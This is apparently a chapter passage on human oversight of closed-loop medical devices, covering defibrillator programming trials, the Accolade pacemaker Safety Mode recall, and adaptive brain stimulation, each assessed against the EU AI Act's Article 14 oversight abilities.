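A defibrillator first measures the time between beats and counts how many fall within a range the clinic has defined as too fast. If enough do, it tries to work out where the rhythm comes from. A fast rhythm that starts in the atria is usually less dangerous than one that starts in the ventricles, and a shock for it is normally inappropriate. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* (Noordman, Rienstra and colleagues, 2023) explains that the device can tell the two apart by analysing the shape of the heart's electrical signal. Some devices use a rule written by engineers to compare the signal with a stored example of the patient's normal beat.

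For many dangerous rhythms, an implantable defibrillator first tries a painless burst of pacing and prepares a shock only if that fails. Many models check the rhythm again before delivering the shock and cancel it if the dangerous rhythm has stopped.

A defibrillator can also identify a rhythm correctly and still treat it unnecessarily. Noordman and colleagues cite research in which about 35% of episodes of ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm from the ventricles, ended by themselves. They also say that fewer than a third of treatments save a life. Waiting longer before treating avoids some unnecessary treatments.

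*Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* describes the ADVANCE III trial, which randomly assigned patients to devices that required either 18 fast beats out of 24 or 30 out of 40 before delivering treatment. At 200 beats a minute, the longer count adds at least 3.6 seconds to the wait. It led to fewer inappropriate shocks without increasing the risk of fainting.

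### The MADIT-RIT trial

MADIT-RIT, the 2012 randomised trial of defibrillator settings, enrolled 1,500 patients who were at risk of a dangerous rhythm and were receiving their first device. The American College of Cardiology's *Review of Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality with ICD Programming (MADIT-RIT)* (2014) gives the exact settings the trial compared. The table shows how long each group's devices waited before treating a fast rhythm.

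| Programming | 170–199 beats a minute | 200–249 beats a minute | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.5 seconds | 1 second | 1 second |
| High-rate | No treatment | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Delayed | 60 seconds | 12 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

The main measure was the first inappropriate treatment, whether a burst of pacing or a shock. Delayed programming reduced it almost as much as high-rate programming, with a hazard ratio of 0.24 against 0.21. Most of the difference was in pacing, although *Optimal Strategies* presents the 0.21 as a reduction in shocks. Inappropriate pacing affected 104 patients in the conventional group, 20 in the high-rate group and 25 in the delayed group. Inappropriate shocks affected 31, 14 and 15 patients, respectively.

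Shocks alone therefore fell by about half. With roughly 500 people in each group, doctors had to use the high-rate settings in about 30 patients to spare one of them an inappropriate shock during the trial. That is still a large benefit for a change that takes a few minutes to program.

Deaths from any cause also fell with high-rate programming (hazard ratio 0.45, 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.85). With delayed programming the ratio was 0.56, but the interval of 0.30 to 1.02 was consistent with no benefit. The exact size of the reduction is uncertain because few people died. *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT* reports 71 deaths over an average follow-up of 1.4 years, 40 of them from heart problems.

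It is not clear why the new settings saved lives. The number of appropriate shocks did not differ significantly between the groups, so the American College of Cardiology suggests that unnecessary bursts of pacing may be more harmful than doctors had thought. *Mortality Reduction* found a death rate about six times as high among patients who received appropriate shocks. That does not prove the shocks were harmful, because a failing heart is more likely both to need a shock and to stop.

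The new settings also carry a risk, since a device that waits longer may let a patient faint. Fainting was not significantly more common in either group, but the confidence interval for high-rate programming ran from 0.71 to 2.47, so the trial could not rule out a more than twofold increase. The results also may not apply to people with permanent atrial fibrillation, a common cause of mistaken shocks, or to people who already had a pacemaker or defibrillator, because the researchers excluded them.

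*AHA*, Stuart's news report on the Boston Scientific-funded trial, quotes the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff advising doctors to favour "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy". Wilkoff accepted that devices would then miss some important rhythms in exchange for fewer deaths overall. Someone has to make this trade-off in advance, and the patient should have a say, since there will be no chance to ask during an episode.

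People with older implants benefit only if a clinic calls them in. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* points out that far more people have defibrillators programmed before these trials than receive a new one each year. A clinic that reviews only new patients would leave most of its patients with devices that shock too readily.

### Remote monitoring

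With remote monitoring, the implant sends data by radio to a unit in the patient's home or to a phone app, which forwards them to the clinic. Staff can check stored episodes, the battery and the wires without a visit. If a device has begun to mistake electrical noise for fast beats, staff may be able to change its settings or repair a wire before the device delivers a shock.

Noordman and colleagues cite a substudy of the ECOST trial in which remote monitoring reduced inappropriate shocks, and they note that guidelines recommend it for this reason. Boston Scientific's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2024) cites a 2023 expert consensus that gives remote monitoring its strongest recommendation and the highest grade of evidence. A reduction in shocks does not show that clinics respond quickly to every kind of fault. The speed of their response depends on how often someone reads the alerts and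 whether the patient can come in.

Remote monitoring helps most with faults that develop slowly. A patient who visits the clinic once a year may carry a faulty device for almost 12 months before anyone notices, while an alert can reach the clinic much sooner.

### Magnets and cancel buttons

A magnet is the closest thing these implants have to a stop button. A clinician holds it against the skin over the device, which detects the magnetic field. A pacemaker then usually paces at a fixed rate, regardless of the heart's own signals. A defibrillator usually stops treating fast rhythms but continues to pace if the patient needs it. Both normally return to their programmed behaviour when the clinician removes the magnet.

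The magnet is most useful in an operating theatre. Surgeons often seal blood vessels with an electric current, which a pacemaker may wrongly detect as heartbeats. A magnet keeps the pacemaker sending pulses. A defibrillator could misread the same current as a fast heart rhythm, and the magnet prevents it from delivering a shock. Staff need an external defibrillator ready because the magnet also stops the implant from treating real fibrillation.

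Ambulance and emergency staff can also use a magnet to stop repeated mistaken shocks in a patient who is awake. The first shock comes within seconds, too soon for them to prevent, but the magnet can prevent later ones. Staff first have to recognise that the shocks are mistaken, normally by recording the heart's rhythm from outside the body. A magnet is poorly suited to untrained people at home because, without that recording, a patient or relative could block a shock needed to save the patient's life.

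A magnet's effect depends on the device's model and settings, and clinicians can switch the magnet response off on some devices. Other strong magnetic fields can trigger this response by accident. In the laboratory study *In Vitro Assessment of 3T MRI Effects*, some pacemakers recorded a switch to magnet mode during MRI scanning.

Noordman and colleagues propose a cancel button for patients. Before treatment, a phone or smartwatch would sound an alarm, and a patient who felt well could press the button to delay the treatment. An unconscious patient would not press it, so the defibrillator would treat them as it does now. The alarm could repeat every 10 seconds for a minute, every minute for the next nine minutes, and every five minutes for the following hour. Someone whose fast rhythm lasted all 70 minutes would have to respond about 27 times, although a blood-pressure sensor could reduce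 that number.

Patients with wearable defibrillators can already cancel a shock by pressing two buttons at once. This shows that a patient can sometimes override a device safely, at least when the rhythm is slow enough to leave them conscious. The phone version is still hypothetical. Noordman and colleagues acknowledge that an alarm could distract a driver, that some patients would find the responsibility frightening, and that a bystander might press the button when the patient needed the shock. They suggest that the device should treat very fast rhythms even if someone presses the button, which leaves the patient without an override in the most urgent cases.

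### The Accolade battery fault

In December 2024, Boston Scientific warned doctors about a fault in some pacemakers in its Accolade family, which includes heart failure devices that pace both ventricles together. The affected pacemakers, all built before September 2018, made up about 13% of the family, or about 203,000 devices worldwide, according to MedTech Dive.

The cause was the way some workers had processed part of the battery. This left an unexpected concentration of lithium salts, which could raise the battery's internal resistance as it aged. The voltage a battery can supply is roughly

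$$V = E - I R$$

where *E* is the voltage with nothing connected, *I* the current the device draws and *R* the internal resistance. Ordinary pacing needs little current, so a high resistance hardly matters. The radio needs much more. When it switched on to send data, the voltage could drop below the minimum and the pacemaker's system would reset.

The pacemaker switched permanently to Safety Mode, a backup mode with fixed settings, after three resets within 48 hours. Clinicians could not change those settings or return the device to normal, so they had to replace it. About 70% of the switches happened while staff were checking the device in a clinic, so the check itself could trigger the failure. Most of the rest happened in daily life.

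Boston Scientific's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2025), sent in August, attributes all confirmed cases of this fault to the wireless radio, which remote monitoring also uses. The company had nevertheless advised clinics to keep monitoring patients remotely and to replace the devices of those most at risk. FDA's *Accolade Pacemaker Devices by Boston Scientific* (2024) notes that only a clinic visit or remote monitoring can reveal that a device is in Safety Mode. Without monitoring, a patient's device might have stayed in that mode until the next appointment.

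Boston Scientific's older Ingenio pacemakers could also enter Safety Mode because of high battery resistance, and the company issued a warning about them in 2021. The Heart Rhythm Society later relayed an updated rate of 8% after 9 years, 12% after 10 and 49% after 11. Cardiovascular Business' *FDA announces recall of 48,000 Boston Scientific pacemakers, CRT-Ps* quotes the FDA's warning that muscle contractions could stop the Ingenio devices from pacing in Safety Mode and that nobody could reprogram them afterwards.

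### Why the backup mode endangered patients

Safety Mode paces the ventricle at 72.5 beats a minute unless the device senses a natural beat first. This may be enough until surgery for someone whose heart still beats by itself, but the way the device senses beats can endanger someone who depends on the pacemaker.

In Safety Mode, the pacemaker measures the signal between the tip of the wire and its own metal case, which sits near the chest muscles. Other pacemaker settings use two electrodes close together in the heart, where muscle signals are weaker. Safety Mode is also sensitive enough to count a signal as small as 0.25 millivolts. If a woman with no natural rhythm lifts a heavy bag, her chest muscle may produce signals that the pacemaker counts as heartbeats. Each one restarts the pacemaker's timer, so it sends no pulse to her heart.

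Safety Mode includes a response to electrical noise, in which the pacemaker sends pulses regardless of what it senses, but this did not always prevent pauses. Boston Scientific warns that asking patients to tense their muscles in the clinic does not reliably predict who will have them.

*Safety of a pacemaker mode intended to protect patients* (Bahbah, Hauser and colleagues, 2025) reports that Boston Scientific acknowledged in 2023 that Safety Mode could interrupt pacing for about 20 seconds. That is long enough for a patient with no natural rhythm to lose consciousness and fall.

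A magnet would normally help, because it makes most pacemakers send pulses regardless of what they sense, but Safety Mode disables this response. An ambulance crew that recognised the problem would need to pace the heart another way, such as with an external machine connected to pads on the chest.

Safety Mode can harm patients in other ways. It does not provide the coordination between the atria and ventricles that some people with heart failure need. Its pulses are strong enough to make the diaphragm or chest muscles twitch, and they drain the battery faster. Replacing the device is also risky, because electric surgical tools can interrupt pacing, and pacing stops when the surgeon lifts the case out of the body.

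### Injuries and deaths

In its first notice, Boston Scientific reported two deaths, both of pacing-dependent patients whose devices had entered Safety Mode outside a clinic. HealthDay's *Boston Scientific Recalls Accolade Pacemaker Devices* gives an early count of 832 injuries. According to FDA's *Pacemaker Correction*, the company had reported four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries associated with the issue by 18 March 2026.

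The number of injuries is hard to interpret. By August 2025, Boston Scientific had counted 1,360 switches to Safety Mode caused by the battery fault, among about 1.8 million devices distributed worldwide. The later injury total is almost twice the number of switches. Early replacement surgery, which Boston Scientific describes as the most common outcome, may explain part of the difference, but the FDA does not count those operations separately from falls or cardiac arrests.

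The risk from Safety Mode was low for most patients but serious for some. Boston Scientific estimated that 3.27% of the affected heart-failure pacemakers would enter Safety Mode within 117 months, compared with 0.14% of standard dual-chamber devices outside the original group within 102 months. The company also cited a study at US veterans' hospitals in which 52% of at-risk patients whose pacemakers entered Safety Mode had a major complication, such as fainting, a fall with injury, a pause in the heartbeat or death.

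Bahbah and colleagues compared Safety Mode with the backup modes in Abbott's and Medtronic's pacemakers by searching ten years of reports to the FDA. They found 648 major adverse events, 537 of which involved Safety Mode. These counts are not rates, a limitation of the FDA database that *When signals diverge, what MAUDE can and cannot tell us* also points out.

Reports described interrupted pacing or false sensing in 204 of the 354 fainting episodes with Safety Mode, but in none of the 71 with the other two companies' backup modes. This suggests that the design of Safety Mode caused some of the harm and that a safer backup was technically possible.

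### A remedy in several steps

Boston Scientific initially advised doctors to replace an affected pacemaker once its battery had four years or less left, if the patient would be in danger in Safety Mode. It did not recommend replacing every device, since surgery also carries risks. For at-risk patients who kept an affected pacemaker, it suggested that staff keep resuscitation equipment nearby during checks and have the patient lie down.

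In August 2025, Boston Scientific released software that tests the battery every day with very short radio bursts. If the battery's resistance is high, the pacemaker sends an alert. If the resistance keeps rising, the device turns off its wireless radio before repeated resets can trigger Safety Mode. This protects pacing but stops remote monitoring. The company then stopped recommending preventive replacement for patients whose devices had the new software.

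A month later, Boston Scientific's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2025) described two problems with the update. The pacemaker did not turn off every kind of automatic radio activity, so a small risk of Safety Mode remained. Also, a magnet near the device, which doctors use as an override to keep patients safe, could distort the battery test and cause the pacemaker to wrongly shut down its wireless radio, ending the clinic's remote monitoring.

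A second update, released in March 2026, corrected both problems. Boston Scientific's letter that month also extended the recall to all the family's heart-failure pacemakers and all its dual-chamber pacemakers with extended-life batteries. Each of these devices has a 7.6% chance of needing early replacement because the software turns off its radio. Devices that need early replacement are expected to lose about 11% of their service life. In August, the company had told doctors that preventing Safety Mode would not affect the pacemaker's service life.

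Clinic visits still carry some risk, because placing a wand over a pacemaker to communicate with it can trigger Safety Mode in patients who depend on pacing, are not monitored remotely, and have an extended-life battery with three years or less left. If the updated pacemaker turns off its wireless radio because of the battery, the clinic no longer receives a specific alert. Instead, after 14 days, the patient appears on a list of people who are not being monitored. Staff who assume the patient has just unplugged the home unit could miss the warning. Boston Scientific is working on another software update.

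Clinics had to install each update in person, so this remedy depended on clinics finding the right patients and keeping up with four letters in 15 months. Keeping up with such notices can be hard. Ren, Baruffini and colleagues (2026) gathered 956 reports from 20 countries for *Clinical significance of field safety notices concerning implantable pacemakers and defibrillators* and found only 121 distinct notices after removing duplicates. Many of the 121 were updates to earlier notices. Doctors who want to search the notices have to visit each national authority's website, because the relevant part of the EU's shared database is delayed.

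### What counts as a halt in a safe state

The Accolade case shows that whether a device has "come to a halt in a safe state", in the words of Article 14, depends on the patient. The same fallback settings could keep one person comfortable until surgery and make another faint while carrying groceries. A manufacturer therefore can't show that a fallback mode is safe by testing the device alone.

Boston Scientific had reason to keep Safety Mode simple, because a pacemaker whose computer keeps resetting may no longer have reliable stored settings, and a few fixed values are less likely to fail. The company intended the mode for emergencies, not long-term treatment. But a simple mode could still use less sensitive sensing and respond to a magnet. Pacing without sensing would prevent the pauses, although a pulse at the wrong moment in a natural heartbeat can occasionally set off a dangerous rhythm.

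Clinicians also need a way to reverse the halt. *High‐impedance alerts with pulse generator—Lead mismatch* describes a different automatic safety switch, which changed how pacemakers sensed the heart after an abnormal measurement from a wire. Electrical noise then stopped pacing in some patients. Staff could restore the earlier setting with a programmer, whereas reversing Safety Mode required surgery. However, the switch recurred in five patients, and two patients with significant pauses had early surgery.

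Planned fallback modes can also cause harm. As the battery nears the end of its normal life, some pacemakers save power by pacing more slowly or no longer coordinating the heart's chambers. *Adverse clinical events caused by pacemaker battery depletion* cites a survey of 266 patients at this stage, of whom 83 had symptoms and 28 had clinical events such as heart failure. A fallback mode that keeps the heart beating may still be unsafe if it runs for weeks.

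A safe halt for a pacemaker should mean that the device keeps pacing the particular patient reliably until someone can restore or replace it. The manufacturer should test the halt under close supervision in people who have no natural heart rhythm, while they move as they would at home.

### Securing remote access

Every route that lets a clinician read or change an implant could also let someone else do so. Ren and colleagues found unauthorised access to computer systems among the problems in the notices, though it was rare, and Noordman and colleagues consider security one of the largest obstacles to their cancel button. Manufacturers can require staff to prove who they are and can limit what anyone may do remotely. But strict controls can hinder an emergency doctor in another city, who may need to access the device of a patient they have never met. A magnet works without a password, but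 only within reach of the patient. It makes sense to let clinics read data remotely but to require physical presence for changes that could stop treatment.

### Who has Article 14's five abilities

Article 14's five abilities serve only as a yardstick for these implants, which mostly fall outside the Act.

| Ability | Clinic | Patient and people nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor the device | Yes, through settings, recordings and alerts | Only through symptoms |
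| Guard against automation bias | Yes, if staff check the signal behind the device's label | Rarely |
| Interpret the output | Yes, after an episode | A patient can feel a shock but not tell whether it was needed |
| Override a decision | By changing settings in advance | Trained staff with a magnet can prevent repeated shocks |
| Stop the device safely | Usually, by reprogramming it | Trained staff can do so briefly with a magnet |

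The clinic depends on equipment that can fail. If a pacemaker has turned off its radio, the clinic cannot monitor the patient between visits, and no one can interpret an episode that the device did not record. Staff can reprogram a working defibrillator to stop delivering shocks, which may be right for someone close to death but leaves other patients unprotected. They can also change how a pacemaker paces, but they must never stop the pacing in a patient without a natural rhythm.

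When an Accolade pacemaker had entered Safety Mode, the clinic could find out from a remote alert or a visit, but it could not change any settings. A magnet had no effect either, so the only way left to override the device was surgery.

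## Adaptive brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease and epilepsy

People with an adaptive brain stimulator for Parkinson's disease can switch from closed-loop stimulation back to constant stimulation. Pacemaker patients have no such option. If the brain stimulator makes an error, patients usually have time to switch, but they have to notice the error first. Because the device acts on the brain, it may affect their ability to do so.

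The stimulators on sale for Parkinson's disease and epilepsy compare brain signals with thresholds or patterns that clinicians choose, so they probably aren't AI under the AI Act. Researchers have used machine learning mostly to decide which signal a stimulator should follow.

### How a brain rhythm changes the current

Many people with Parkinson's disease take levodopa, a drug that replaces the dopamine their brains no longer make. Its effect rises and falls during the day, but conventional deep brain stimulation stays constant. The stimulation can therefore be too strong at some times and too weak at others (Marks, 2024, *Taming Parkinson's Disease with Intelligent Brain Pacemakers*). Patients may become stiff and slow as the drug wears off, or have uncontrolled movements (dyskinesia) when its effect peaks.

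Adaptive stimulation adjusts to a brain rhythm that the implanted electrodes record, electrical activity in the beta band (13 to 30 cycles per second). This signal is usually stronger when the patient is slow and stiff, and weaker when the drug or the stimulation is working. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) reports that beta activity accounts for only about 17% to 20% of the differences in symptom severity between patients, and that it is a poor guide to tremor. The weak link to differences between patients may matter less than it seems, because the controller compares a patient only with the same patient at other times.

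A clinician sets upper and lower limits on the current before the controller takes over. In the procedure that Stanslaski and colleagues describe, the upper limit is the highest current that controls the patient's symptoms off medication with minimal side effects. The lower limit is the lowest current that still controls them on medication. To choose the thresholds for the slower version, the clinician measures the beta signal for 30 seconds at each limit with the patient off medication.

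Suppose a man's stimulation current can range from 2 to 3 milliamps, and his beta signal averages 100 units at the lower limit and 60 at the upper one. In dual-threshold mode, the controller raises the current when the signal is above 100, lowers it when the signal is below 60, and otherwise holds it steady. If a full rise takes 2.5 minutes, a 30-second burst of beta activity adds 0.2 milliamps. In single-threshold mode, the same burst would raise the current to 3 milliamps in less than a second, and it would fall just as quickly afterwards.

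The limits provide most of the protection. Whatever happens to the signal, the man receives between 2 and 3 milliamps, and his clinician has seen how he responds to both. But the clinician chose the lower limit while the man's medication was working. If the signal is weak for some other reason after the drug has worn off, 2 milliamps may not be enough.

A patient describes a similar problem in *The Pros and Cons of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation (aDBS)* (2026), a September blog post from Tomorrow Edition. He had long championed the technology, but for several weeks his stimulator often dropped to its lowest permitted current, a level suited to sleep. He attributes the drops to a beta signal too weak for the algorithm. One account can't establish how common this is, but it shows that a controller can stay within its limits and still undertreat someone for weeks.

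The signal can also be wrong. Koeglsperger and colleagues warn that heartbeats and body movements can contaminate the beta recording and trigger or suppress stimulation. They consider the built-in safeguards (current limits, smoothing and short waiting periods) basic. A controller that only checks thresholds can't tell a patient who is doing well from an electrode that has stopped picking up the rhythm. It would be safer for the device to treat an implausibly weak signal as a fault and return to constant stimulation, the default that Koeglsperger and colleagues recommend for patients without a reliable signal.

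### The ADAPT-PD trial

The main evidence comes from the ADAPT-PD trial, which Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues reported in *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025). The trial enrolled 68 people in the United States, Canada and Europe who were already stable on constant stimulation. According to Medtronic's *BrainSense™ and Adaptive DBS (aDBS) ADAPT-PD clinical trial overview*, 23 dropped out before the main evaluation, largely because of the screening criteria or for personal reasons. Thirty of the remaining 45 tolerated both adaptive modes and tried each for 30 days in random order, without knowing which was which. The other 15 tried only one.

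Patients recorded their symptoms every half hour for at least three days. The researchers counted the hours of "on" time (when symptoms were under control) without troublesome dyskinesia. A patient counted as a success if they had at most two fewer of these hours a day with adaptive stimulation than with constant stimulation. The success rate was 91% in dual-threshold mode and 79% in single-threshold mode, well above the required 50%.

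The researchers chose the two-hour threshold post hoc, and it was easy to meet. Someone who lost an hour and a half of good time every day would still count as a success. The result shows that most people who completed setup did not do much worse with adaptive stimulation.

It is less certain that patients did better on adaptive stimulation. They gained an average of 1.3 good hours a day in dual-threshold mode and 0.6 in single-threshold mode, but they knew when they had switched from constant stimulation, and hope may have influenced what they wrote in their diaries. Medtronic, which makes the device, accepts that it cannot conclude that adaptive stimulation is superior. Results also varied widely between patients. Koeglsperger and colleagues report that 22 patients had more good time in dual-threshold mode and 13 had less, while in single-threshold mode 13 had more and 16 had less.

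Side effects were most frequent while clinicians were adjusting the settings, when 13 patients had dyskinesia and 12 had worse Parkinson's symptoms. Reprogramming resolved all the stimulation-related side effects except one case of insomnia. In the 30-day evaluations, 8 of 35 patients had side effects from stimulation in single-threshold mode and 5 of 40 in dual-threshold mode, none of them serious. Clinicians' adjustments were therefore essential to the treatment, and a clinic that switched on the adaptive mode and didn't see the patient again for six months might get worse results.

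After the evaluation, 44 of the 45 remaining patients (98%) chose to stay on adaptive stimulation, or 65% of all who enrolled. Koeglsperger and colleagues add that about 45% of patients preferred adaptive stimulation even though their diaries showed less good time with it. These patients may have valued something the diary didn't measure, such as steadier days, or they may have expected a newer treatment to be better. Each patient supplied both the diary and the preference, so neither is an independent check on the other.

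Regulators approved the device before these results appeared in a journal. Medtronic (2025) announced European approval under the MDR on 13 January 2025. US approval followed in February. It was based on ADAPT-PD, according to Healio's *FDA approves first adaptive deep brain stimulation system for Parkinson's disease* (2025). The full paper came out in September, so outside researchers could not examine the post hoc threshold in print until about seven months after the US decision.

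### Personalised signals and learned controllers

A smaller trial gives better evidence that adaptive stimulation can improve on constant stimulation. *Personalized chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation outperforms conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (Oehrn, Cernera and colleagues, 2023) reported on three patients, and the final paper, *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation versus conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (2024), reported on four. The researchers used statistics and machine learning to search each patient's brain recordings for the signal that best predicted that patient's most bothersome symptom. They settled on a faster rhythm, in the gamma band, that is strong when levodopa is working.

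Each patient spent a total of about a month on each treatment, in randomly ordered blocks of several days, without being told which one was active. *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* reports that time with the most bothersome symptom fell by about 50%. In two of the first three patients, wrist monitors confirmed that symptoms fluctuated less, so the result did not depend entirely on the patients' own judgement. None of those three reported feeling the stimulation change, so it would have been harder for them to guess which treatment was active.

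The choice of signal also determines how a stimulator responds when the signal disappears. A beta-controlled stimulator lowers the current when its signal is weak, but the gamma-controlled ones raised it. Gamma activity fades during sleep, so Oehrn and colleagues' first three patients spent about 96% of the night at the higher current. Losing the signal would push a beta-controlled device to its lower limit and a gamma-controlled device to its upper limit, and a clinician has to know which to expect before deciding how far apart the limits can safely be.

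It is unclear whether a controller like this would be AI under the AI Act. NIH's *Personalized deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (2024) describes it as a machine learning system. In the 2023 account, however, machine learning helped to choose the signal, and the researchers then designed an algorithm that reduced the current when that signal was high. Under the Commission's guidelines, using machine learning in development makes this design harder to exclude from the Act's definition of AI than one whose thresholds a clinician measured by hand.

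Newer studies are also small. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, eight patients used the commercial dual-threshold system for two weeks. The group's overall well-being improved, but the improvement was clear in only three patients. Six chose to stay on adaptive stimulation. The patients knew which treatment they were getting. New Atlas' *Brain pacemaker could help Parkinson's patients walk again* covers a five-person study of a stimulator that responds to each phase of a step. Participants reported fewer falls, and those who stayed in the study kept using the adaptive mode for more than a year after a blinded comparison at home.

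*Transformer-based long-term predictor of subthalamic beta activity in Parkinson's disease* describes a system closer to a learned controller, a neural network trained to forecast how a patient's beta signal will change over months. The aim is to build stimulators that tune themselves. Beta activity drifts as the disease and medication change, so automatic tuning might have helped the patient whose current kept dropping. But it would also move the thresholds without a clinic visit, which would reduce oversight by clinicians who supervise mainly by setting them and make fixed current limits even more important.

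A planned trial may answer some of these questions. UC Davis' *Optimizing Adaptive DBS for Parkinson's Disease* describes a randomised, blinded comparison of constant stimulation with two ways of programming the adaptive mode, one using only clinic recordings and the other using recordings from both the clinic and home.

### Responsive neurostimulation for epilepsy

NeuroPace's responsive neurostimulation system treats epilepsy when drugs have failed to control it and the seizures start in one or two places in the brain. The FDA approved it in 2013, according to *Transforming Epilepsy Care*. Surgeons fix the stimulator in the skull and place electrodes in or on the brain. A physician specifies which patterns of electrical activity seem to predict that patient's seizures, and the device stimulates when it detects them (*Effects of central nervous system electrical stimulation on non-neuronal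 cells*). It delivers brief pulses many times a day and does not stimulate in between, whereas stimulation for Parkinson's normally never drops to zero.

Clinicians supervise the detector rather than individual pulses. They review the recordings of brain activity that the device stores, look for patterns the detector missed or misidentified, and adjust the settings over months.

According to *Clinical trials of surgical neuromodulation therapies for epilepsy*, clinicians originally set the device to stop seizures from spreading, but more recently they have generally tuned it to respond to abnormal activity between seizures. The frequent stimulation is meant to calm the affected network over the long term. The device's individual decisions are therefore almost impossible to judge, because a pulse delivered when there is no seizure may be exactly what the clinician wanted. Clinicians can tell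 whether the settings are good only from the trend in seizures over many months.

The best evidence that stimulation works comes from a trial in 191 adults who had had epilepsy for an average of 20.5 years, according to *Closed-loop Neurostimulation*. All received the implant, but for 12 weeks the researchers switched on stimulation in only about half, and neither patients nor assessors knew which half. *Epilepsy and Neuromodulation* reports that seizures fell by 37.9% with stimulation and by 17.3% without it. The proportion of patients who responded well did not differ between the groups during those 12 weeks.

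After the blinded period, all participants could receive stimulation, and the reduction grew to 44% after one year and 53% after two. *Proceedings of the Ninth Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* reports a median reduction of 75% after nine years. It also reports an 82% reduction after three or more years in a study of real-world use, and a median reduction of 68% after one year in interim results from a study that the FDA required after approval.

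These later figures have no comparison group. The 17.3% fall without stimulation shows that seizures can become less frequent for other reasons, perhaps because people tend to join a trial when their epilepsy is unusually bad. Over nine years, doctors also change patients' drugs, and patients who do poorly are more likely to give up the device. But people who have had seizures for two decades rarely improve this much on their own. The follow-up is good evidence that patients who keep the implant continue to do well, but it can't show how much of the gain comes from retuning. Researchers could measure this by randomly assigning some patients to keep their first effective settings while clinicians retune the others.

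### Judging a device with the brain it stimulates

In 2016, the ethicist Philipp Kellmeyer and colleagues argued that the design of a closed-loop brain device affects what its user is accountable for. *Closed-Loop Brain Devices in Offender Rehabilitation* quotes their example of an epilepsy implant. A patient whose implant works without involving them has some responsibility for having accepted it, but is not accountable for any particular seizure. If the implant instead displays the current seizure risk and the patient ignores a warning, they may be morally and legally accountable for what happens next.

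More control can therefore bring more blame. This seems fair if a man sees a clear warning, drives anyway and has a seizure at the wheel, but less fair if the display has given forty false warnings that month. According to *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, Kellmeyer and colleagues wanted regulation to come from wide public deliberation because rules made by experts alone could overlook the needs of the most vulnerable people.

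Their argument works best if the patient's judgement is sound, but a brain stimulator may change that judgement. Koeglsperger and colleagues list mood, thinking and sense of identity among the things that automated stimulation might affect. *Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity* imagines a woman with a closed-loop stimulator for depression who goes to a close friend's funeral and realises that she isn't really sad. The device has classified her grief as worsening depression and counteracted it. The example extends a real case, but *Translational prospectives for deep brain stimulation and low-intensity focused ultrasound neuromodulation* notes that Parkinson's disease is the only use of adaptive deep brain stimulation that the FDA has approved. The woman notices that something is wrong, but oversight would be harder if the stimulation also removed her sense that she ought to be sad.

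There is little direct evidence of how patients experience this. In interviews for *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 57% of researchers raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control. One thought that patients see a tremor as a malfunction but mood as part of who they are, which is plausible but is a researcher's guess. *Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology*, a review of clinical studies, found none that explicitly discussed patients' self-determination or control over their own mental processes.

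The usual reply is that patients can tell when their symptoms get worse and can then switch back to constant stimulation. This is convincing for movement symptoms. The blogger noticed that his stimulation was too low, and Koeglsperger and colleagues cite studies in which patients reliably guided the programming of their own stimulators with simple rating scales. Stanslaski and colleagues told ADAPT-PD participants to pause the adaptive mode whenever they felt it wasn't working well. Pausing it restored their earlier constant settings.

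Being able to switch back to constant stimulation protects patients less well against changes in mood and impulsiveness, because a patient who has become reckless but feels wonderful has no reason to switch. Oehrn and colleagues looked for this kind of harm and found no worsening of depression, anxiety, apathy or impulsiveness. The result is reassuring but comes from only three people. Constant stimulation also affects the brain, so switching back doesn't give the patient a neutral state from which to judge, but it does return them to a condition that they and their family know.

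Before the adaptive mode is first switched on, it would be sensible for the patient to choose someone who sees them often and allow that person to contact the clinic about changes in the patient's behaviour. That person should be able to prompt a review but not operate the stimulator, because families can mistake a patient's decision they dislike for a side effect.

### Article 14's abilities at home and in the clinic

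If Article 14 applied to these stimulators, the Parkinson's patient would best meet its requirement that a person be able to stop the system safely. Marks explains that users of the research device could leave the adaptive mode or turn off the treatment entirely with a hand-held controller. Switching to constant stimulation is safer than turning everything off, which can bring back stiffness and tremor. Constant stimulation stays safe only if its stored settings still suit the patient, so clinics should test them periodically even if the patient never uses them.

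The patient can't usefully override a single adjustment but can suspend adaptive mode, and the clinician can change the limits and thresholds at a visit. This division of control works reasonably well for problems that develop over days.

Monitoring the device and interpreting its data require both the clinician and the patient. With the stimulator used in ADAPT-PD, the clinician can see up to 60 days of the beta signal and the current. But the device stores the signal as ten-minute averages, which hide most of what a controller does when it reacts in less than a second. If the clinic sees the patient twice a year, the clinician also has no record of about four of every six months. The patient knows when they took their levodopa and when they froze in a doorway, and can trigger a 30-second recording of brain activity during such an event. Without that information, a clinician who sees a low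 beta signal may conclude that the treatment is going well.

Patients and doctors may also trust the device too much. Parkinson's disease gets worse with time, so when a stimulator undertreats a patient, the patient and their doctor can easily blame the disease. A planned week of constant stimulation would help to tell undertreatment from progression of the disease.

In epilepsy, the clinician has most of the five abilities. Patients may not notice a seizure as it happens or remember it afterward, so even a careful diary can be incomplete. The clinician can check the diary against the stored recordings, change what the device detects, or turn off stimulation while the patient continues taking medication.

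## Automated anaesthesia and ventilation: a clinician in the room

A trained clinician is usually close enough to take over from a closed-loop device in an operating theatre or intensive care unit, which should make these devices easier to oversee than implants or insulin pumps. Trials show that they often hold a measurement nearer its target than clinicians do by hand, but have not shown that more patients survive. The clinician's presence protects patients less than one might expect. In one experiment, doctors let through about one in six dangerous doses from an AI system, although they had plenty of time to think.

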